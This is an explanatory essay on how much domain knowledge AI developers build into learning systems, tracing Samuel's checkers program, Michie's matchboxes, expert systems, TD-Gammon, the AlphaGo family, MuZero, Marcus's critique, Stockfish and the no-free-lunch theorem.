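# How much domain knowledge AI developers need when systems learn tasks themselves

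## Where domain knowledge can enter a learning system

Machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with programs that improve at a task through data or experience. In ordinary programming, whoever writes out the steps of a task has to know the task or work with someone who does. The developer of a learning system may know much less about the task. How much less depends on the system and on what one counts as domain knowledge, meaning knowledge specific to one task or field, such as Go strategy, chemistry or medicine.

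Checkers offers a small test of whether someone who plays a game badly can build a program that plays it well. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to play a better game than the author of its program in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. According to his abstract, the machine started with the rules, "a sense of direction", and an incomplete list of board features that might matter, with no indication of how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad.

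In his 1959 paper, Samuel predicted that learning should eventually remove the need for much of the detailed work of programming. Later writers often credit him with the stronger idea of computers that learn "without being explicitly programmed", a phrase that does not occur in the paper.

### Written rules and trained models

A developer can write domain knowledge into a system as a built-in rule. For example, a conventional checkers program might have a rule to offer exchanges of pieces whenever it is ahead. A trained model has a formula, sometimes a very large one, with adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters. A training procedure that works in many domains with little change is a general learning method.

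In 1960 Donald Michie, a British researcher with little hope of getting time on a computer, built a machine out of 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses it to introduce machine learning in *Machine Learning Explained*. Each box stands for a position in which the machine has to move, and holds beads whose colours stand for squares of the board. A human operator finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead without looking and plays the square of that colour. If the machine loses, the operator throws away the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator puts each bead back in its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. The machine has 1,087 parameters, all of them visible, and each is the number of beads of one colour in one box.

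The extra beads are a reward, and the scheme is an early case of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The matchboxes are weak at generalisation, the use of what a system has learned in situations it has not met before, because a lesson in one box changes nothing in the others. Michie partly made up for this by letting a position share a box with its rotations and mirror images, which cut the number of boxes from 2,201 to 304 and made a lesson from one corner of the board count in all four. Michie supplied this knowledge of symmetry himself; the machine did not learn it. His shortcut is a simple inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

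### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

During the 1970s and 1980s, much of the field instead tried to write expertise down. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines an expert system as a program that applies substantial knowledge of a specific area to solving problems. MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s, advised on bacterial infections using several hundred rules that its builders had worked out with physicians. A typical rule was that if an organism has a certain stain, shape and growth pattern, it probably belongs to a certain genus. DENDRAL, another Stanford system, inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments.

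Edward Feigenbaum, who helped build DENDRAL, promoted this work as "knowledge engineering". In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he credited several systems with expert-level performance in scientific and medical inference. In *Tiger in a Cage* (1993), he described expert systems as often reaching "world-class levels of competence" in narrow areas. Feigenbaum was not a neutral judge, and Bobrow and colleagues complained in 1986 of unrealistic expectations, but expert systems did succeed in narrow areas.

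However, the rules took a lot of work to produce. A knowledge engineer had to interview or test human experts and find a compact way to express what they understood. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, which traces the point to Feigenbaum's 1977 paper, calls the difficulties of this work the "knowledge bottleneck", though "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" is the more usual term. One difficulty is that many tasks have no expert to interview.

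A knowledge engineer could begin such a project as a novice in medicine or chemistry, so some developers started without knowing the domain well before learning systems became common. Their projects still depended on an expert who could put the knowledge into words, a dependence that learning can remove.

### Seven entry points

*Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, stresses how domain knowledge enters both the formulation of a problem and its solution. Brooks, writing almost sixty years after Samuel's paper, makes the stronger claim that every successful application of machine learning is hard won by people who first analyse the problem, then choose the algorithms and design how data will reach them. He wrote before general-purpose language models became widespread, so whether his claim holds for every application needs checking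 case by case. The table lists where to look for domain knowledge, with Michie's matchboxes as the example.

| Entry point | What a developer can put there | In the matchbox machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the environment | Which actions are possible and what follows from them | Beads only for empty squares |
| Input representation | Which facts about a situation reach the learner, and in what form | One box for all rotations and reflections of a position |
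| Architecture | The form of the model, and so what it can express | A separate set of beads for each box |
| Training data | The examples or games that the system learns from | Games against a human opponent |
| Reward | What counts as success, and by how much | Three extra beads for a win, one for a draw, lost beads for a defeat |
| Search or inference procedure | How the system gets from the model to a decision | One random draw, with no looking ahead |
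| Testing | The yardstick by which people judge the result | The share of games won |

Developers can supply almost no domain knowledge at one of these points and a great deal at another. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, but its developers still gave it the rules.

Knowledge that enters through the training data is easy to overlook. Michie reported that his matchbox machine was winning most of its games after playing 220. Brooks and others who simulated the machine got much worse results. Brooks suspects that Michie trained it on deliberately chosen games and then played rather carelessly against it. If so, some of Michie's skill went into the beads through the moves he chose, and someone inspecting only the machine's design would not find it.

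### Samuel's program, point by point

Samuel saw two ways to make a machine learn. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which might lead to general-purpose learning machines but seemed far beyond what the hardware of the day could do. The other was to build a highly organised system that could learn only certain specific things and would need reprogramming for every new application. He chose the second because he could make it work.

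Samuel wrote the rules of checkers into his program himself. He considered definite, known rules necessary for this kind of study, and said that many economically important problems lack such rules.

Samuel also designed the search procedure. The program generated its possible moves, the possible replies, and so on. It scored the positions at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming it would pick the highest score on its own turns and its opponent would pick the lowest (the "minimax" procedure). It looked at least three moves ahead and continued, up to a limit of 20, while captures were pending, because a score taken in the middle of an exchange is unreliable. That stopping rule is a modest piece of checkers knowledge. Samuel noted that the program played a fairly interesting game even without learning, so learning does not account for all of its strength.

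Most of Samuel's domain knowledge went into the input representation. The learning part of the program worked on numbers, each measuring one feature of the position. Samuel supplied 38 such features, with 16 in use at any time and 22 in reserve. (He called them "parameters", a word that now refers to the weights attached to them.) He defines them square by square in the appendix. One gives a point for holding both "bridge" squares of the back row while the opponent has no kings. Another registers the threat of a fork, and several measure mobility or control of the centre.

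Samuel had tried and failed to score positions in more abstract ways, without the usual concepts of checkers. He also found no satisfactory way to make the program invent features. He had to leave out some concepts that expert players appeared to use because he could not define them well enough to program them. Expert systems such as MYCIN faced the same bottleneck on a larger scale more than a decade later. Some of the features he did include had no connection with checkers lore, and he found them more or less by accident.

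The architecture was a weighted sum:

score = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Here each f is a feature, each w is a learned weight, and P is the advantage in pieces. A plain sum cannot represent a feature that matters only when another is present, so Samuel also built combined features that equal 1 when two simple features are within set ranges and 0 otherwise.

Samuel's checkers program did not change P, its measure of piece advantage, through learning. Samuel fixed its sign, valued kings against ordinary men at three to two, and arranged the calculation to favour exchanges when ahead. P defined the program's goal, alongside the final aim of leaving the opponent without a move. Samuel pointed out that with the sign reversed, the program would only learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers. A footnote gives another reason to keep P fixed. Training aimed to make the program's scores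 agree with later scores, and a program free to choose everything could achieve this by scoring a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

The program learned its weights from experience, mostly through self-play, in which a system produces its training games by playing against itself. Samuel ran two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score that look-ahead produced one turn later. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the features that had raised it deserved more weight. For every feature, the program kept a running figure between −1 and +1 that measured how well the sign of the feature's contribution matched the sign of the error. Each update moved that figure a fraction 1/N of the way towards +1 or −1, with N between 16 and 256. The feature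 with the largest figure got the maximum weight, the others got smaller weights in proportion, and a negative figure reversed a feature's sign. Features that ranked last too often went back to the reserve. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. When Alpha had received a set number of black marks for losing, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it away from weights that had stopped improving. The encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* describes this tuning of weights as the first successful application of reinforcement learning.

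In a first series of 28 games, the program's play rose from extremely poor to what observers described as better than average. Its progress was erratic, with at least 20 different features holding the largest weight at some point. Samuel then made the updates more cautious and ran a second, steadier series. After 13 or 14 games, it was clear that many of the features had started with the wrong sign. After 42 games, the largest weight belonged to a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre. Samuel had supplied the components of that feature, but the program learned how much weight to give it by playing.

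Human expertise also came in through testing. Samuel had the program follow recorded games by masters and computed (L − H)/(L + H), where L is the number of legal moves that the program rated below the master's move and H the number it rated above. A value of 1 means complete agreement. In the self-play experiments he used this only to measure the program's play, and he refused to give it standard openings. For a separate version, which improved by memorising positions, he used the same measure to select fixed weights by hand. The worst set he tried scored 0.2, and the one he kept scored about 0.6. McCarthy and Feigenbaum's obituary *Arthur Samuel* (1990) describes a further step, in which the masters' games became training data and the learning program adjusted its criteria to choose the moves that experts recommended in *Lee's Guide to Checkers*.

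### How well it played

The claim that Samuel's program outplayed him rests on his own statement. The 1959 paper contains no game between them and no measure of how well Samuel played. Wiener (1960) repeated the claim in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* and drew conclusions about human control that Samuel later disputed.

Samuel's checkers program became widely known for a single win in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom McCarthy and Feigenbaum, as well as Brooks, present as the Connecticut state champion. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a correction by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built a much stronger checkers program. Nealey did not win that title until 1966, and he lost the game through an elementary mistake, moving his last guard off the back row. Later in the game the program weakened its own back row and gave him a chance to draw, although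 features for guarding that row had been on Samuel's list since 1959. In a rematch Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program lost all eight games against the two contestants for the world championship. A year later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that it still could not outplay masters.

So a developer without a master's knowledge could build a program that beat ordinary players, probably including himself. An amateur can list things worth counting on a checkerboard. A machine is better suited than a person to working out the relative weights of sixteen of them and using those weights to evaluate every position several moves deep.

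### What developers know, what they build in and what the data contain

The claim that a system learned "without domain knowledge" can refer to what the developer knew, what was built into the system's design, or what its training data contained, and the three often differ. A developer may know more than the system receives. Samuel, for example, knew that standard openings existed but left them out. He also built in features whose value he could not judge, hoping that a long and redundant list would cover what mattered. This part of the design drew on little knowledge, and it worked because training could demote the features that proved unhelpful.

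Data can contain knowledge that the developer neither has nor writes down. A programmer who trains a system on *Lee's Guide* has to convert the moves into a form the machine can use, but does not have to understand why a master preferred them. The resulting program still relies a good deal on the knowledge of human experts.

Samuel expected built-in knowledge to persist. He thought that getting the program to generate its own features might require starting from theories proposed by people who had studied the game. This went against his earlier philosophy, but he thought learning procedures for economically important problems would very likely need similar compromises.

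## Learning board games from their rules

Samuel wrote the rules, features and search procedure of his checkers program by hand. Over the following sixty years, developers of game-playing systems let the systems learn much of this instead. The progression from TD-Gammon through AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero to MuZero shows how much knowledge of a game a strong program needs from its developers. Each system also used better networks or more computing power, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing that knowledge.

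### TD-Gammon, with and without hand-made features

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used a neural network (a formula made of layers of weighted sums) to estimate who would win from a given position. The program learned by playing against itself. Much like Samuel's program, it corrected each estimate towards the next one, and it corrected the last estimate towards the game's actual result. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning.

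Sutton and Barto's textbook describes successive versions of TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program. The first version had no features for backgammon strategy. Its 198 inputs recorded little more than the number of pieces at each position and whose turn it was, although Tesauro chose an encoding that marked out a lone piece, which the opponent can hit. After about 300,000 games, this version played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, including Tesauro's own Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' moves and used hand-made features.

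Tesauro then restored the hand-made features and kept the self-play. The new version lost to leading human players by only 13 points over 51 games. A later version, with more training and a short look-ahead, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Learning from a plain description of the board had been enough to match other programs, but Tesauro's program reached master level with the hand-made features. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, lists backgammon among several games in which self-play had produced strong programs only with handcrafted inputs.

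### AlphaGo and human games

Before AlphaGo, Go programs reached strong amateur level by using handcrafted features to guide their search. DeepMind's AlphaGo guided its search mainly with two neural networks. A policy network assigned a probability to each move, and a value network estimated who would win. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. The value network learned from games that the policy network played against itself.

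AlphaGo still relied on human games, handcrafted features and "rollouts", in which the program judges a position by quickly playing the game out to the end. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4 games to 1 in March 2016.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the handcrafted features and the rollouts. It has a single network, whose parameters θ start as random numbers. The network takes a position s, together with the recent positions before it, and returns two outputs:

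(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p contains a probability for every move, including a pass, and v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 to +1. Both outputs are random before training.

The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one after another and keeps statistics on them. For each move a in each position s of the tree, the search stores the network's probability P(s,a), the number of visits N(s,a), and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions reached through that move. Every simulation starts from the current position and keeps choosing the move with the highest

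Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(total visits to moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the constant k sets how much the search explores. The second part is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the visits accumulate, so that what the search finds gradually outweighs the network's first guess. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses the resulting v to update the averages along the path.

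After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the search gives each move a probability π proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the number of times it visited that move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, τ is 1, so the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, τ is close to zero and the program plays the most visited move. The program also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that any move may be tried.

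The program plays both sides until the game is over and the rules determine a winner. (To save time it resigns hopeless games, but the developers had it play out 10% of games to check that it was not giving up too early.) Each position then becomes a training example with two targets, the search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

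l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the forecast of the result was. If v was 0.2 and the player won, it equals 0.64. The second term, a sum over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. If the search split its visits 70 to 30 between two moves and the network gave each a probability of 0.5, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The third term is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant (0.0001), which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the training games.

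The updated network then guides the next searches. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The best network produces the next 25,000 games, and training draws its examples from the most recent 500,000 games.

The training loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone. The network learns to predict immediately the moves that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find, and the improved network then guides the search to even better moves. Training also uses z, the actual result of each game, because otherwise the network could learn to agree with its own search when both were wrong. Since the rules of Go determine both the legal moves and the winner, developers can generate an unlimited supply of correctly scored games without human expertise.

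### The domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero

In their methods section, Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge that AlphaGo Zero uses, which is also what a developer would have to replace for another game of the same general type:

1. The rules. The search uses them to work out the positions that follow from a series of moves and to score finished games, and the program receives the legal moves in each position. A game ends after two passes or 722 moves.
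2. Tromp-Taylor scoring, an explicit way of counting points, during search and training. The scoring that people use is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders.
3. The grid. The input has the form of a 19 × 19 image, so the network's structure matches the board.
4. Symmetry. Rotated and mirrored positions enlarge the training data, and the search evaluates each position in a random orientation. The program also represents the board from the side of the player to move, because swapping the colours changes nothing except komi, the points that White gets for moving second.

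The developers state that AlphaGo Zero uses no domain knowledge beyond what they list. They even left out the ban on filling in one's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, which all earlier programs had built in. The list leaves out the tree search and the type of network because neither is specific to Go. However, the developers tuned the search settings for Go, using an automatic procedure that maximised strength in self-play.

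### Human games against self-play

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so this score does not measure what it gained by dropping human games. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same set of games, switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

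To isolate the effect of the training data, DeepMind trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games from an online Go server. This network predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. Better move prediction did not make it the stronger player, however. The player built on the self-taught network overtook the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also made smaller errors in predicting who won the professionals' games (a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207).

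The human-trained network only imitated human moves, so this comparison does not show whether human games are a useful starting point for self-play. AlphaGo Master is a closer test. It used the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the handcrafted features and rollouts. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games, then beat Master by 89 games to 11, so human games were at least unnecessary for reaching that level.

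AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later came to prefer some previously unknown ones. It learned to read "ladders" only late in training, although human beginners meet these long capturing sequences early.

The developers still needed human players for testing. Ratings based only on self-play are unrealistically high, so the developers anchored the scale with AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. A program that beats strong opponents can still have weaknesses, and researchers have since beaten top Go programs with strategies designed to exploit such weaknesses.

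### From Go to chess

Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero, a single method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017). They stopped using symmetry, even for Go, because chess and shogi do not have it. They also stopped tuning the search for each game and dropped the trial matches between old and new networks. They still gave the system the rules, along with encodings of the board and moves that follow from the rules. The table lists what a developer has to change to move the system from Go to chess. A "plane" is a grid of numbers the size of the board, for example with a 1 wherever there is a white knight.

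| Part | Go | Chess | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Placing and capturing stones, scoring | Legal moves, checkmate, draws | The laws of chess |
| Input | 17 planes: both sides' stones in the last eight positions, and the colour to play | 119 planes: six types of piece per side and repetitions in the last eight positions, plus colour, move count, castling rights and moves without progress | The pieces, castling and the drawing rules |
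| Output | 362 moves: 361 points and a pass | 4,672 moves: 64 starting squares times 73 kinds of move | How each piece moves and how pawns promote |
| Result | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | That draws exist |
| Exploration noise | 0.03 | 0.3 | Roughly how many legal moves a position has |
| Longest game | Stop and count the points | Stop and call it a draw | Roughly how long games last |

The network's general design, the loss, the search and the training schedule do not change. Nothing in the table concerns strategy, so the developer does not need to know that a rook is worth more than a knight, or that an exposed king is in danger. Someone who could write a program to referee chess would know nearly enough. Even the tailored encoding of moves mattered little. When Silver and colleagues replaced it with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

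AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game because the trained parameters do not carry over. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. For chess, DeepMind generated 44 million self-play games in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. A developer with little chess knowledge would still have needed a great deal of computing power.

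The 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish used chess knowledge that AlphaZero did without. Like Samuel's program, it evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features, among many others pawn structure, king safety, trapped pieces, and having both bishops. It also had a book of openings and tables of perfect endgame play. Much of its search relied on chess knowledge too, for instance to decide which lines to cut short.

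In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, though the two ran on different hardware. Against the shogi champion program Elmo, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

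### MuZero and the rules

AlphaZero's search still used a perfect simulator of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced that simulator with a learned model. The earlier systems used the rules during search to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game, but MuZero's search does not use them for any of these tasks.

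MuZero combines three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h converts the observed positions into a "hidden state", a set of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The function f returns move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely on hidden states.

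In training, the system applies the dynamics function g to five successive moves of a recorded game. The loss compares the predictions at each step with the move probabilities from the search, the eventual result and, in games that have them, the points scored along the way. The hidden state does not need to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. The network soon stops proposing illegal moves, since none occur in the games it trains on. If the search runs past the end of a game, the network should keep predicting the same result.

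MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. The same method, with a different input and fewer simulations per move, also set new records for mean and median score across 57 Atari games and beat the best previous system, R2D2, in 42 of them.

MuZero looks ahead "without any knowledge of the game rules", as Schrittwieser and colleagues put it, but a program that implements the rules still has to carry out each real move, supply the legal moves for the current position and report the result. The developers encoded chess moves by starting square, target square and type of promotion. They also extended the chess input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, presumably because a game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. MuZero's developers therefore needed to know about as much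 chess as AlphaZero's did. MuZero's approach helps more in domains where people can let a system act and observe what happens but cannot write an accurate simulator.

### Marcus's objection

Silver and colleagues described both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a "blank slate". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this overstated. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the formula

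cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be minimal, perhaps just a procedure for adjusting weights after a reward. (Citing a no-free-lunch theorem, he accepts that a can never be exactly zero.)

Marcus argues that DeepMind's programmers supplied a good deal under each of the first three headings. They built in the rules, the shape of the board, the handling of symmetry, and the tree search, which contributes to both a and r. They also chose convolutional layers, which look for the same local patterns everywhere on the board. He adds that most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's 17 authors knew Go well. Fan Hui was one of them, and ten had worked on the original AlphaGo.

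He contrasts these programs with DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, which had no rules or tree search and whose only game-specific inputs were the screen, the score and the joystick moves. He reasons that if that system could not have mastered Go, the Go programs owe part of their strength to what their developers built in. He suspects that DeepMind tried the system on Go and did not report the failure, but offers no evidence.

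The argument from symmetry is the weakest. Marcus noted that AlphaZero did not use symmetry for chess and treated this as a choice based on human knowledge. But AlphaZero did not use it for Go either, and it still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. AlphaZero had played 21 million training games by then, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, so extra experience (e in Marcus's terms) may have made up for the missing knowledge (k).

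In 2018, Marcus wrote that board-game systems could not learn the rules and depended entirely on programmers to supply them. A year later, MuZero planned with a learned model instead of programmed rules, without losing playing strength. Marcus had also expected that a system for both board games and video games would need more innate machinery than a system for only one of them. MuZero combines tree search with its learned model, so it has more machinery than the Atari system, but it has less built-in knowledge of each board game than AlphaZero.

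Marcus's point about tree search holds up best. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated most probable. The search also supplied the targets that trained the network. AlphaZero and MuZero both kept the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches helped much less in Atari games, where MuZero played well even with a single simulation per move. This fits Marcus's view that different kinds of problems benefit from different built-in mechanisms.

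There is less evidence on whether these systems need convolutional layers. Chess suits such layers less well than Go does, since pawns move differently depending on where they stand and a queen can act across the whole board. AlphaZero still succeeded at chess, so a close match between network and game is not essential. But MuZero also has convolutional layers, so none of these systems shows what happens without them.

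A list of the system's contents cannot answer the objection about the team, which concerns what the developers knew. Experts may have helped decide what to try and recognise when something had gone wrong. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, had earlier written Giraffe, a chess program that learned through self-play. Still, almost the same settings worked in three games, which suggests that applying the finished method takes far less expertise than inventing it.

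Much of the disagreement is about what "blank slate" means. Silver and colleagues claimed that their systems had no domain knowledge beyond the rules, and tree search and convolution are not knowledge of Go. Marcus was asking whether the systems had any built-in structure, and they had plenty. This distinction matters when generalising from these games to other tasks. Marcus concluded that the mechanisms may well suffice for two-player games without chance or hidden information, but warned against assuming that they suffice more widely. MuZero extended them to single-player video games. However, its developers say that it does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. It also scored zero in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where human testers averaged 4,753 points.

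### Stockfish since AlphaZero

After Stockfish's defeat, its developers adopted part of its opponent's approach. On 6 August 2020, they added a small neural network called NNUE, which had first appeared in shogi programs and runs efficiently on ordinary processors. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network scores a position from basic inputs. The engine then uses the score in an alpha-beta search, a version of minimax that skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. *Stockfish NNUE* explains that the engine was at first a hybrid, using the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the hand-written evaluation otherwise.

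Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation in July 2023, and the first official release without it was version 16.1, in February 2024. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) lists a development build from 11 July 2023 that already includes the change, and the release note for 16.1 describes that version as the one that removed the code. But the Chessprogramming wiki dates the removal to Stockfish 16, released on 30 June 2023, and a copy of the project's own wiki on Lichess dates it to August 2023.

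The developers described the old evaluation as "probably the best of its class" in their message for the change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. It made up about a quarter of the engine's code, yet removing it weakened the engine by only about 2 Elo points in tests of 100,000 games each. By then the engine used it only in positions nearly decided by a large difference in material. An engine relying on it throughout would have been about 250 points weaker, according to the wiki copy on Lichess. The developers could use match statistics to make this decision, without judging whether each piece of chess advice in the code was sound.

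Some of the chess knowledge moved into the training data. NNUE learned from scores that a moderate-depth search had given to millions of positions. Stockfish's own search used the hand-written evaluation until 2020, so any scores it supplied for the first networks would have reflected the chess knowledge in that evaluation. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the developers used billions of positions from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, for Stockfish 14 in 2021.

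The hybrid approach has done well. Leela Chess Zero was the other finalist in most of the major engine tournaments that the Stockfish project listed in 2023, and while working on version 17 the Stockfish team won the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship for the ninth time in a row. In the project's own tests, Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. Stockfish is mixed evidence for Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat built-in expertise. Learning has replaced the programmers' rules for what makes a position good, but people still design the search. Some of its shortcuts depend on facts about chess, such as the value of a captured piece or the rarity of positions in which a player would be better off not moving.

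## Why every learner needs built-in assumptions

AlphaZero's developers left out nearly everything people know about playing chess well, but they still had to choose a network, a training procedure and a search. Every developer has to make choices like these because training data cover only some of the cases a system will meet. Many functions can fit those cases equally well but give different outputs for the rest, so something other than the data has to determine which one the system learns.

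This selection depends on the learner's inductive bias. That bias can come from the architecture, which limits the functions a model can represent, or from the training procedure, which reaches some of those functions more readily than others. It can also come from an explicit term in the loss, such as AlphaGo Zero's small penalty on large parameters.

Many inductive biases are not built-in rules, because they contain no domain knowledge. The penalty on large parameters favors simple functions in general, and a developer could use it unchanged for speech or medical scans. By contrast, "the board looks the same when rotated" is knowledge about Go, and it is false of chess, where pawns move in only one direction. A network that treats all rotations of a Go board alike therefore has an inductive bias that is also a built-in rule. Other assumptions, such as those in convolutional layers, fall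 in between. These layers assume that the same local patterns matter everywhere, which suits photographs and Go boards but makes little sense for a table of patient records whose columns are in no particular order.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a lamp has two switches and a learner has to predict from their settings whether the lamp is on. The learner has seen three of the four cases.

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp |
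|---|---|---|
| off | off | off |
| off | on | on |
| on | off | on |
| on | on | ? |

If either switch can complete the circuit by itself, the lamp is on in the fourth case. If the house has staircase wiring, in which flipping either switch always changes the lamp, the lamp is off. Both answers fit the three observations, so choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data, such as an electrician's knowledge of the house.

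A learner will still give an answer. Suppose it has a weight for each switch, adds up the weights of the switches that are on, and predicts "on" if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold cannot be below zero, because the lamp is off when both switches are off. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because the lamp is on when either switch is on alone. The sum of the two weights therefore exceeds it too, so the learner has to predict that the lamp is on when both switches are on. No choice of weights can represent staircase wiring. The architecture determines this prediction, even though the developer built in no knowledge of lamps.

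The lamp can be on or off in each of four cases, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible behaviours. Whatever the learner sees in the first three cases, exactly two of the 16 fit, and they differ on the fourth. Any learner will predict the fourth case correctly for one and incorrectly for the other, so if all 16 behaviours count equally, it is right for eight of them. The same is true of larger problems. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and after a learner has seen 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ behaviours, or almost 17 million, still fit. For any one of the 24 unseen settings, the lamp is on in half of these behaviours and off in the other half.

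David Wolpert published a general theorem of this kind in 1996. Averaged over all problems with two possible answers, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They also describe a version that does not average over problems. For every learner, there is a task that it will probably do badly and another learner will do perfectly.

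Wolpert's result does not imply that each domain needs its own specially designed learner, although people often cite these theorems to argue that. His average gives equal weight to every conceivable world, and in nearly all of them the lamp's behaviour is no more orderly than a list of coin flips. In such worlds, 1,000 observed settings contain no information about the other 24. Real wiring, proteins and board games are far more orderly.

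### A general preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues measure order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces a given output. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the list itself. Among all strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) have a program k or more bits shorter than the string. For example, at most one string in 1,024 has a program 11 or more bits shorter.

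No general method can compute the exact complexity of a data set, but any compression gives an upper limit, and a trained classifier can be used to compress the answers. If the classifier gives the correct answer a probability p, recording that answer takes about −log₂ p bits. If p is 0.9 every time, 10,000 yes-or-no answers take about 1,520 bits, plus the bits needed to store the classifier, instead of 10,000. Goldblum and colleagues used this method on sets of images and on tables of data from various fields, and most of the answers compressed far better than random ones could. Real data sets are therefore very unlike the typical data set in Wolpert's average.

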